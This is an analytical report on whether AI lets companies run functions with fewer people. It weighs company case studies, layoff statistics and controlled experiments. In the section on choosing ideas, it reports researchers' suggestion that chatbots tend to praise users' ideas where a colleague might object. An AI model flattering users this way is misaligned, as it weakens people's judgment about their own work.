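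IBM automated much of its human resources work and used the savings to hire in other areas. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs. He thought AI could replace 30% of about 26,000 such jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. Two years later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had still gone up, because automation had freed money to hire programmers and salespeople.

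IBM's headcount gives this claim little support. Its annual reports show that its workforce shrank by about 4% during 2024, and in November 2025 the company said it would cut a further low single-digit percentage of its staff. But in February 2026 it announced plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Recruits in human resources would step in when the chatbot fell short and talk to managers, instead of answering every question themselves.

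IBM, often cited alongside IKEA, probably did not turn the administrators who answered questions about holiday leave into its new programmers. A firm can put everything it saves into new jobs and still dismiss the people whose work it automated. Those employees need new work that suits their skills. Inbound representatives could move to outbound sales quickly because the two jobs are so similar.

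### When cheaper output creates more work

A single company can find new work for nine people fairly easily. Whether it can do the same for a whole function depends on how much more output it wants once each piece costs less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the amount buyers want by about 1.5%.

Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by *k*, labour is the only cost, and the firm passes on the whole saving. The price falls to 1/*k* of what it was, so buyers want *k*^*e* times as much. Each unit needs only 1/*k* as much labour. The total amount of labour therefore changes by a factor of

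*k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

If output per worker doubles, a team of ten changes as follows.

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Output | Labour needed | Team of ten becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as much | About 7 people |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 10 people |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as much | About 14 people |

Marketing departments don't usually sell their work, so the price here is what the company spends to produce an ad or a report. Elasticity will vary widely between tasks. A company that needs one sales report a month won't want two just because reports have become cheaper, so *e* is close to zero. It may want many more versions of an ad, as Publicis Sapient did, though the hundredth version will probably add much less than the tenth.

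The formula is too optimistic for a marketing budget as a whole, because labour is only about a quarter of it. Most of the rest goes on advertising space, software and agencies. If output per worker doubles and other costs stay the same, each campaign becomes only 12.5% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company would run about 22% more campaigns and need only 61% as much labour as before. The elasticity would have to be above 5 to keep the whole team busy. The formula works better where labour is nearly the whole cost, as it was for Vercel's sales enquiries.

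Banking is a well-known example of demand saving jobs. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped reduce the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. By these figures, the number of tellers fell by about 7%, rather than the 35% it would have fallen without the new branches. Deregulation also encouraged banks to expand, so cash machines were only part of the reason for the growth in branches.

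### Why the remaining tasks become more valuable

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, argue in *O-Ring Automation* that automating some of a worker's tasks can make the worker's time more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole product, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In such work, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so an excellent sales pitch is worth nothing if it goes to the wrong company.

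In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and does each task better the longer they spend on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

Suppose a salesperson divides a 40-hour week equally between research, writing emails, meeting customers and negotiating. If each task has a quality of 1, and the week's output is the four qualities multiplied together, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over the research and emails and does them just as well, leaving the salesperson 20 hours each for meetings and negotiation. If doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, output quadruples to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the qualities were added instead, output would rise by only half, from 4 to 6.

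Poor automation lowers output by the same multiplication. If AI did the research and the emails only half as well, output would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, and the company would gain nothing. Publicis Sapient's failed campaign system had a similar problem, and no one spent extra time on the remaining tasks to make up for it.

Vercel hopes for such a gain in sales. Grosser said that for as long as she had worked in sales, salespeople had spent only 30% to 40% of their time with customers, and that agents could ideally raise this to 70%. Tunguz, who writes about software companies, calls this double the human contact. But the second hour with a customer is rarely as useful as the first, so output would probably rise by much less than in the invented example.

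Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers can earn more while automation is partial. They also conclude that when tasks depend on each other, forecasts that just add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses. Their argument gives a firm a reason to keep salespeople, but how many it keeps still depends on demand. If each one sells four times as much, the firm needs four times as many willing customers to keep them all. The benefit to workers also disappears if AI becomes good enough to do the last few tasks.

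### If AI takes over the new work too

Vercel may already be automating the jobs it moved people into. Grosser described sending nine people to outbound sales, and said in the same interview that her engineers were starting to build agents for that work too. They began with smaller customers, where one person usually decides what to buy. Ben Salzman, a former colleague of hers who founded an AI sales company, expects AI to match products with buyers so well that nobody will need to do outbound prospecting.

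Agents can already do some of this work. SaaStr uses them to sell tickets to its own events, and they sent 19,847 messages in six months. That is more than 3,000 a month, compared with 75 to 285 for each of its previous human representatives. About 6.7% of the people contacted responded, roughly twice the industry average that SaaStr cites. Vercel has also raised its quotas, and if each representative really does bring in 30% more, seven people can do what nine did before.

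Grosser says AI will take over outbound sales unevenly, with sales to very large companies last. A purchase at one of these companies can involve ten people and a procurement department, and the seller has to work out which part of the business to approach. She expects agents to help with the research for some time before they contact such customers themselves. SaaStr also stresses that its own results required a huge amount of human work to train the agents and review their output.

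Vercel's recruitment is consistent with this. It has advertised for a representative with at least two years of outbound experience to approach large companies, and for a Global Director, Sales Development, to build and expand the whole team. Both adverts are undated, so they don't prove that Vercel kept hiring after its agents took over inbound enquiries.

The new work also doesn't have to last a whole career to be worth doing. Sales development is an entry-level job that people hope to leave for a better one. Two years in outbound sales could prepare a representative to become an account executive, even if AI did most outbound work by then. Two more years of work would be worth much less to a 55-year-old call-centre worker who had just retrained as a design adviser.

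This reply works better for current employees than for people looking for their first job. Vercel no longer has the nine inbound posts where beginners used to start, and it could shrink its outbound team in the same way, by moving people to other work and not replacing them. Similarly, new branches protected American bank tellers' jobs for years, but the number of tellers fell once customers moved to online and mobile banking.

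Each further move also requires another part of the company that needs people. A fast-growing firm can keep finding one, but a firm with flat sales may do so only once or twice before it has to cut jobs or pay people it has no work for.

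## The case that company stories prove little

People on both sides of the argument cite Vercel. SaaStr (2026) advertised a conference talk by Vercel's chief operating officer with the claim that the company had "replaced 90%" of its sales development team with AI agents. In another article, SaaStr reports that Vercel moved those people into other jobs. Both descriptions are accurate, because nine of the ten people stopped handling enquiries and Vercel dismissed none of them. But someone who saw only the conference programme would probably conclude that nine jobs were lost.

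Sceptics doubt that accounts like this can settle anything about headcount. The best-known cases drew attention because they are striking, and the firms behind them usually have something to sell. Nobody knows what would have happened at those firms without AI. Employers also attribute job cuts to AI when the cuts have other causes or happen before the AI works.

### Why famous cases look so good

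Suppose 1,000 companies try to shrink their marketing departments with AI, and on average AI makes no difference to their size. Some departments will still grow and others shrink for other reasons, such as a big customer leaving or two people resigning in the same month. If these changes follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of departments ending up within 10% of their old size, the three that shrank most will have lost around 30% of their staff. Conference organisers will want to hear from those three. Each can describe its AI tools truthfully, and the audience will still be misled about what AI does to a department.

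AI saves time on many marketing tasks, so its average effect is unlikely to be zero, but selection makes that effect look larger than it is. Only about 8% of the marketing chiefs in Boston Consulting Group's 2026 survey had begun to connect several agents and let them run some campaigns, and the famous examples come from this group. Anthropic also selected within its own staff by interviewing "power users" of Claude Code, so its collection of interviews would not include an employee who tried the tool for a week and gave up.

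Companies with unremarkable results rarely become case studies. Khaled Yafi, who runs the drinks manufacturer The Berry Company, told Daftari that AI had streamlined some of its marketing but that he was struggling to trace any increase in sales to AI. His experience may be closer to the norm, though it too comes from only one company.

SaaStr reports that 1.25 humans and 20 AI agents closed 140% of what its all-human sales team had closed the year before, but it admits that the AI boom over the same period may have lifted its sales. If the boom alone would have raised sales by 40%, the agents added no sales, although SaaStr still needed far fewer people. If the boom alone would have raised them by 10%, the humans and agents sold about 27% more than the old team would have. SaaStr had no second team selling without agents that year, so it can't tell how much of the increase came from the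 boom.

### What the publishers have to sell

Anthropic ends its account of Austin Lau's work by inviting readers to start using Claude Code. Vercel offers a version of its sales agent as a template, *Lead Agent*, that other companies can run on its platform. One of the fuller accounts of how Vercel built the agent is *Build an AI Agent That Replaces 90% of Your Sales Team*, by Tenex, a consultancy that offers to build one for the reader. Klarna doesn't sell AI, but it sold shares when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025, and investors like a company that can grow without hiring.

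A company that writes about its own tool can still be right, and often knows the tool's users best, but its interest shows mainly in what it leaves out. In AirOps' notes on his talk, Lau says his biggest early mistake was asking Claude to build everything from a single prompt. He waited 45 minutes for something that didn't open. Anthropic's page also covers his first projects, but mentions only "some troubleshooting". AirOps has an interest too, since it sells marketing software and its notes include Lau's praise for it.

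Stories also become exaggerated as other people retell them. Vercel's chief operating officer said only that the share of enquiries turning into sales opportunities had stayed flat, but according to the conference programme, pipeline had gone up. Tenex's title refers to 90% of a sales team, and BestBlogs, which carries a summary of the podcast interview, describes a ten-person sales team reduced to one. The ten people handled inbound enquiries, and the experiment did not include the colleagues who closed the deals.

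### An audit of the three main cases

| | Anthropic | Klarna | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's interest | Sells the AI tool | Was courting investors | Sells the platform the agent runs on |
| Starting point | No earlier growth marketing team | 5,527 or 7,400 employees in the whole firm | 10 or 20 sales development representatives |
| Unit counted | Minutes per step, number of ads | Employees, and full-time equivalents of customer service | People handling inbound enquiries |
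| Comparison | Lau's own earlier working times | Klarna itself in 2022 | The same team before, and a trial with people and agent side by side |
| What happened later | Hired a search engine specialist | Recruited human service staff again | Began building agents for the outbound work that nine people had moved to |

None of the three cases compares the firm with a similar one that did not use AI. They also measure different things, so adding or averaging their figures would make no sense.

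Anthropic gives two sets of times for making ads, and they imply very different gains. Writing copy went from two hours to 15 minutes, an eightfold gain, while producing an ad went from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, a sixtyfold gain. The larger gain made the headline, but it is less certain because the account is inconsistent about whether the half-hour saved is per ad or per batch. If a batch contains ten ads, a per-ad saving would total almost five hours, ten times the per-batch saving.

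Neither figure includes the time that product marketers and copywriters spent on the examples Claude works from. A company without such staff would have to get other employees to write the examples or hire someone to do it.

Anthropic's other marketing teams report their savings in different units. Customer marketing saves ten hours a week, product marketing saves five to ten hours per launch, partner marketing spends 40% less time preparing for trade shows, and digital marketing is five times as productive as a year ago. These figures don't show how many marketers Anthropic needs. The later hire of a search engine specialist is also hard to interpret, since a company growing that fast adds people almost everywhere, but it does mean that the "team of one" was temporary.

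The size of Klarna's headcount reduction depends heavily on the starting figure. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen from 7,400 to about 3,000, according to HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. That is a drop of 59%, but the more common starting figure, 5,527 employees in 2022, gives about 46%. The higher number probably dates from before Klarna's layoffs in the spring of that year. If so, the roughly 1,900 people who make up the difference left well before Klarna introduced its AI assistant in 2024, so the assistant can't have replaced them.

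The assistant's workload, first 700 and later 853 full-time equivalents, is even weaker evidence about Klarna's own staff, because outside contractors did most of that work. The full-time equivalent figures may also be too high. HRreview reports that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer enquiries and did the work of about 700 people, which would put the whole workload at 1,050 people if every enquiry took the same time. But chatbots tend to get the easy enquiries. If each of the remaining enquiries took twice as long, the assistant would be doing half of the work, or the work of 525 people.

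Cutting headcount also may not cut wage costs. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's total wage costs to stay flat as its workforce shrank, because the savings would go into higher pay. An investor looking for lower costs and a job seeker looking for vacancies would interpret the same fall in headcount differently.

The accounts of Vercel differ on almost every number. The team had either ten or 20 people, and the agent costs either $1,000 or $5,000 a year to run. Tenex and SaaStr both report a 32-fold return, but Tenex applies it to a team of 20 and savings of $2 million, and SaaStr applies it to ten salaries. Tenex's figures imply that the agent costs about $62,500 a year, and SaaStr's imply about $31,000 if each salary is $100,000. Most of either sum must be engineers' time, so the disputed running cost has little effect on the total.

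Whether anyone saved those salaries matters much more. SaaStr tells readers that they would have "saved 10 salaries", but says a few lines later that the ten people moved to more valuable roles. If the ten stayed on Vercel's payroll, the company saved none of those salaries.

Vercel came closest to a proper test. For about five weeks, according to Tenex, the agent assessed every live enquiry without acting on it, while the representatives did the work as usual. The engineer in charge, Drew Bredvick, presented a comparison of their decisions at a weekly leadership meeting. This is better than a before-and-after comparison because both sides saw the same enquiries in the same weeks, so a change in the market could not favour either. But it tested only whether the agent and the representatives agreed on whom to pursue, and Tenex doesn't say how often they did.

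The flat conversion rate, which Tunguz quotes as proof that the agent was as good as people, is weaker evidence than that because Vercel's customers were changing too. If the enquirers became more serious buyers over those months, human representatives might have converted a larger share of them than the agent did.

### Layoffs that employers credit to AI

The most widely quoted American count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%.

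AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in those 11 months, 41% fewer than a year before (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts fell by 92%. But the number attributed to AI more than doubled, so employers have changed either what they do or how they explain it.

The monthly figures suggest that explanations play a large part:

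- In May, employers credited AI with 38,579 cuts, according to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and summarises economic data for traders.
- From August to October, the figure was only about 8,700 for all three months together. This follows from subtracting the other months from Challenger's running totals.
- In November it jumped to 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure, as CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, points out.

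A count like this rises and falls with a few large announcements, so the drop in August and the rise in November don't reflect changes in the quality of AI tools. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN attributes the plan to automation. Ohio, where the company is based, recorded 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This one multi-year plan probably accounts for much of the November total. CME Group advises caution with the data because the report doesn't separate imminent layoffs from later ones.

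Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that the count relies on the reasons employers give, which were not independently checked. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told the magazine that she saw no sign in the labour data of AI replacing large numbers of workers. The count is also small relative to total US layoffs, averaging 13,000 cuts a month when employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

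An employer has reasons to attribute layoffs to AI even when it isn't the main cause. Saying that the company is reorganizing around AI sounds more modern than admitting that it hired too many people or lost customers. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it hasn't taken over anyone's tasks.

### What employers tell the state

Employers give a different answer on New York's official layoff forms. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, American employers must file a notice before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology, according to National Law Review. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs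 to AI or automation. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), and all three had discussed adopting AI tools.

Employers have as much reason to keep AI off a government form as to mention it to investors, so empty checkboxes don't prove the sceptics' view that most talk of AI layoffs is unfounded. Ticking the box invites questions from politicians, unions and journalists, while leaving it empty seems to have had no consequences. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The true number of AI layoffs in New York is probably somewhere in the very wide range between zero and what corporate announcements would suggest.

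Better information may come from a law that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by the employment law firm Littler. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut has had a similar rule since October.

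These notices cover only large layoffs. They don't capture a marketing department that loses three people to resignations and doesn't replace them, or a post that a company decided not to create. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. It was waiting for the governor's signature in August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Until such reports exist, the sceptics' argument applies in both directions, because announcements may exaggerate AI's effect on jobs while attrition and avoided hiring hide some of it.

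### Cuts made before the AI works

An employer can sincerely attribute a layoff to AI and still be wrong about what AI can do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 and reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). In the survey, 21% said their organisations had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% reported smaller ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI that was already in use.

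If these answers are roughly right, most large AI layoffs up to that point were based on what managers expected AI to do. The people affected still lost their jobs, but the layoffs don't show that a smaller team can do the work. That becomes clear only a year or two later, when the company has either coped or started hiring again.

Earlier bets on replacing staff with AI have not gone as planned. Two years after IBM's chief executive predicted that AI could replace thousands of back-office jobs, he put the number replaced in human resources at a couple of hundred. Klarna started recruiting customer service staff again about a year after it had celebrated doing without them. Models have improved much since, so a bet that failed in 2024 might succeed now. Later models may also make up for staff cuts that came too early, and managers will then remember those cuts as foresight.

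Procter & Gamble's plan will be easier to judge than most because it specifies a part of the company, a percentage range and a year. Even so, a workforce 25% smaller in 2030 could result from automation, the sale of factories or weak demand for detergent.

### What one case can prove

A single company story can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. One person at Anthropic ran growth marketing across five channels for nearly ten months, so one person can do that, whatever happened at other companies. It was reasonable to doubt this before anyone had tried.

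Sometimes a single case can also show what caused a change. Lau, who could not program, had built two tools of his own within a week of installing Claude Code. The change was large and sudden, and no other explanation comes to mind. A drop in headcount over three years is harder to explain, because resignations, interest rates and earlier overhiring could all produce it.

How much a case proves about other companies depends on how favourable its circumstances were. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this point about case studies in general in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). A theory that fails under the most favourable conditions will probably fail elsewhere too, while one that succeeds under the least favourable conditions will probably hold in many other places.

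Anthropic had nearly every advantage. It makes the AI, employs engineers who can help colleagues install it, and had a product in enormous demand. A regional insurer can't infer much about its own marketing department from Anthropic's success. It would learn more from another insurer with old software, strict lawyers and a product that generates little excitement. Klarna's experience in customer service is also more useful to the insurer than Anthropic's, since Klarna had staked its reputation on automation and still decided that customers must be able to reach a person.

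A company's story may show that a small team using AI can do the work of a larger one, but it doesn't show how often this will happen. Forecasts about jobs depend on that frequency.

### The facts a case should report

A company's story would count as evidence on headcount only if it included more than hours saved. The company's payroll and accounting systems already contain most of the information readers need.

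- Headcount in the function and in the whole firm, on two stated dates, with contractors counted separately.
- What happened to each person whose work the company automated: dismissed, resigned, moved or still in the same job. A move should come with the new job's title and pay.
- Posts that the company had planned and then cancelled, ideally from a hiring plan that it wrote before it introduced AI.
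- Spending on agencies and outside suppliers before and after.
- Hours that people spend checking and correcting the AI's output, and hours that engineers spend maintaining it. SaaStr recommends that someone review an agent's work for an hour or two every day, which can take up a quarter of a full-time job.
- Help from other teams, such as the copy that Anthropic's copywriters supplied.
- Results that matter to the business, such as sales or complaints, as well as output. Oguz Acar, the marketing professor, described to Daftari an experiment in which teams working with AI agents made 50% more ads per worker, while their campaigns performed no better overall.
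- A comparison with a similar team that did not get the AI, or got it later.
- Other things that changed at the same time, including layoffs, budget cuts and jumps in demand.
- A second set of the same figures at least a year later.

A comparison group is the hardest item for a small company to provide, because it may have only one marketing department. It could still introduce the AI for one product or country first and wait three months before extending it to the rest.

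An invented example shows how briefly a company could report all this. In March 2025 a firm had 600 employees, 12 of them in marketing, and spent $800,000 a year on agencies. A year after it introduced AI agents, it had 640 employees and eight marketers. Two marketers had resigned and two had moved to sales at the same pay. The firm had also cancelled one planned marketing post and cut its agency spending to $500,000. Checking the agents' work took the eight marketers a combined 40 hours a week, and repairs took an engineer one day a week. Sales rose by 5%, compared with 6% at a sister brand that kept its old methods. A year later the department still had eight people. A reader could tell from this account that marketing shrank by a third without a dismissal, that part of the cut fell on agencies, and that the agents probably did nothing for sales.

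## Whether one person with AI can do the work of a team

Two experiments from 2024 come closest to testing whether AI can take a colleague's place, and both have the comparison groups that company stories lack. In one, Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. In the other, members of the American public made online ads with either a human or an AI partner.

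### One person against two at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the Procter & Gamble results, and *Organization Science* published the final version in June 2026. The 791 employees worked in research and development or commercial roles in four businesses: baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop proposing something new for their own business, such as a product, a package or a way to advertise. They worked on real problems from that business, and its leaders would see the best proposals.

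The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair combined a commercial employee with one of the company's researchers, because Procter & Gamble usually staffs early product development that way. The AI was a chat tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in July, and its users got an hour of training. Each person or pair listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had worked in a pair or used AI.

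| | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations (6%) | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations (10%) | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations (10%) | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations means that the average proposal from a person with AI would score higher than about 64% of proposals from people working alone without it. The average proposal from a pair without AI would score higher than about 60% of them.

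One person with AI did slightly better than a pair without it, but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from about 2% worse to 9% better. A fair conclusion is that one person with AI roughly matched two people without it.

Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute during the study, and one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, had earlier consulted for the company. But the researchers registered their main questions and methods before collecting data, and the experts scored the proposals blind, so it would have been hard to bias the main result.

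### How much the second person added

Replacing one of two people with AI in this workshop did not amount to halving the labour, because the second person improved quality by only 6%. Pairs and lone employees each had one day to produce one proposal, so AI had to make up for a colleague's contribution to a single document, which is much less than a colleague's week of work. Two employees working separately without AI would have written two proposals, each only slightly worse than the pair's one.

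In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, AI raised the quality of work by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone and by 0.15 for pairs, though the gain for pairs could be due to chance. From this difference, the paper estimates that about 60% of the gain for people working alone came from AI doing what a colleague would have done, and the other 40% from help that pairs can also use. The researchers treat this split as a rough guide because pairs and individuals use AI differently.

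Proposals by lone employees with AI were also more than twice as long, at about 890 words instead of 380. The experts don't seem to have rewarded length itself, since longer proposals scored no higher among people without AI. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their sentences from the AI, while others used it only to help them think and kept none of its sentences.

### The divide between commercial and research staff

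Companies pair people from different departments because each knows things the other doesn't. Without AI, commercial employees working alone proposed ideas about marketing and selling, while researchers proposed technical ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were equally technical on average, and the scores experts gave them didn't depend on whether they were more technical or more commercial.

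AI also changed the pairs' proposals. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either heavily technical or heavily commercial, probably because one partner had dominated. Most proposals from pairs with AI fell between the two.

AI helped employees who rarely worked on new products a great deal. Without AI, two of these employees working together did no better than one alone. With AI, one of them alone did about as well as a pair that included someone experienced.

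This result supports the case for very small teams more directly than the average scores do. Someone running a function alone has to do work they never trained for, as Anthropic's lone growth marketer did when he built his own software. But a marketer who can write a balanced proposal for a new toothpaste still can't tell whether the formula will stay stable on the shelf. The experts' separate feasibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the experiment ended before anyone tried to make a product.

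### Choosing the best idea

AI improved people's ideas, but those who used it were worse at picking their best one. About 50% of pairs without AI chose the strongest of their five ideas, compared with roughly 37% of individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. AI users still ended up with better proposals, because even their second-best ideas tended to be good.

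The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to praise a user's ideas, where a colleague might object. People may also find it harder to judge an idea they didn't think of themselves. Participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI itself can judge ideas. AI users were less likely than others to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their proposals were better on average.

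A poor choice does little harm when an advertiser can test ads on real customers, because the clicks will show which ad is best. It does more harm when a company must choose a product, a brand name or a year's message before it has any results. A lone marketer making those decisions might reasonably ask a colleague in another department to argue against each choice.

### One person and an AI agent making ads

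Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested work closer to everyday marketing. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 Americans online, paid them $9 each and gave them 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 participants to work with an AI agent and the other 976 to work in human pairs. The researchers didn't tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was a person, but about 95% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

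Partners shared a screen with a chat window, a picture and three text boxes. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and every ten seconds the software prompted it to decide whether to send a message, rewrite the text, or choose or generate a picture. Only a human could submit a finished ad. Both groups could use the image generator DALL-E 3, so even the human pairs had some help from AI.

People working with an AI agent made about 5.8 ads each, 50% more than the 3.9 made by people without one. But a human pair made 7.6 ads between them, so one person with an agent produced about three-quarters as much as two people.

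Nobody in the experiment worked entirely alone, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from AI. If a person with no partner would have made five ads, the AI agent added less than one, and the rest of the gain would come from not having to agree with another person. Small teams would still get that part of the gain without AI.

Participants with an AI partner made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and sent 56% more messages, with more instructions and less small talk. In human pairs, people who chatted more about personal matters also made more ads. The experiment didn't assign people a way of talking, so this may only mean that pairs who got on well also worked well.

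### How the ads performed

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. They scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower, and were equally likely to say they would click on ads from either kind of team. Ju and Aral think the agent was good at writing but poor at judging which picture would attract attention, whereas two people could argue about a picture until both liked it.

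The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. The ads appeared about 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Ads from human-AI teams and from human pairs did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The test could have missed a small difference, since the true effect on the click rate could be anything from a decrease of about 6% to an increase of about 4%.

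Each extra point for text quality was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher. Ju and Aral calculate that the agents' better writing raised clicks by about 1%, or ten more on a campaign that gets 1,000. They argue that companies should look for such gains in individual tasks even when the overall result doesn't change. That advice is useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI, but an effect this small would hardly influence how many marketers a company employs.

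The field test compared individual ads, so its results don't reflect the greater number of ads that human-AI teams made per worker. If the ads are equally good and each takes less labour, the company saves money on production. It still has to pay for ad space, and making 50% more ads doesn't bring in 50% more customers.

### More ads that resemble each other

AI also made the ads more alike. Ju and Aral converted each ad's text into numbers representing its meaning and found that ads from human-AI teams were closer to their group's average. People who left more of the writing to their AI partner got better ratings for their text, but their ads were also more like everyone else's.

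At Procter & Gamble, too, the best and worst ideas on a list were as far apart in quality with AI as without it, but the proposals people wrote with AI resembled each other more in content. This similarity matters little if a company needs only one good proposal, though it matters more in advertising, where a company wants to stand out from competitors who may be using the same models.

Similarity also reduces the value of testing many ads. Suppose each ad has a 5% chance of being a hit. Ten unrelated ads have a 40% chance of including at least one hit, but if the ten are five ideas, each in two nearly identical versions, the chance falls to about 23%. A marketer who makes ten times as many ads may therefore be testing far fewer than ten times as many ideas.

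Ju and Aral write that teams whose messages kept to the task avoided this loss of variety. Their regression supports a weaker claim, because it shows no clear link between such messages and variety. Their suggestion that people brainstorm before using AI seems more promising, though they didn't test it.

### Why a pair is not a department

Neither experiment shows that one person with AI can replace ten. That person would have to produce ten times as much, not counting the extra time spent reviewing the AI's output. If the 50% gain in ads per worker held across a department that only made ads, seven people could do the work of ten. Most departments also plan, buy ad space, report and get approval, which that experiment left out.

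A third experiment, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), randomly divided 435 people into 122 teams of three to five, some with ChatGPT and some without. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), people working alone with AI did as well as the teams without it once the researchers accounted for time spent, but not as well as the teams with AI. Matching a team of three to five is stronger evidence for very small teams than matching a pair, but the lone workers took part in a separate experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Team members also worked together on the same assignments. In a real department, five people often work on five different things, so matching the quality of a shared report doesn't mean one person could do all five jobs.

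*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) finds that creativity fell as teams grew, both among people and among copies of the AI model GPT-4.1. If so, a company might improve its brainstorming by inviting fewer people, but it would still need enough people to carry out the ideas.

The organisers of Procter & Gamble's workshop told partners when to meet and what to produce, which spared them the usual coordination problems. The company's executives had reported that such problems, including finding a time when both departments could meet, could lower the quality of work on new products. The workshop therefore probably understated how much a company gains when one person can do the whole task.

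Teams with AI can do worse when they have to follow a set procedure for using it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap, in which 194 pairs of employees had half an hour to write a plan for using AI in their department. All of them had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half the pairs could work however they liked, while the rest had to meet by video, talk the plan through and let Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The pairs with the set procedure handed in far fewer documents, and the documents were worse.

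Of the 165 people in that group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the procedure. The groups worked at different times of day and a program did the grading, so the difference in quality is uncertain. The number of failed meetings doesn't depend on either, and it supports the argument that handing work between people takes a lot of time and effort. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and the video software, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

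Participants in the advertising experiment could submit ads without anyone's approval. Before the ads ran on X, the researchers removed eight that might have broken rules on violence, sexual content or drugs. In a company, a brand manager or lawyer would do this check, and a single ad they missed could cost more than the department had saved on production.

Companies have to plan for absence, and a one-person function has no cover when that person is away. An employee with 25 days of holiday and sick leave is away for about a tenth of the working year, and on those days nobody is there to notice if an AI agent starts spending the budget on the wrong ads. With two people whose absences are unrelated, both are away only about 1% of the time. Ju and Aral's analysis doesn't capture this advantage. They excluded 83 sessions in which one member of a human pair dropped out or ran out of time, which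 was sensible for measuring how people work together.

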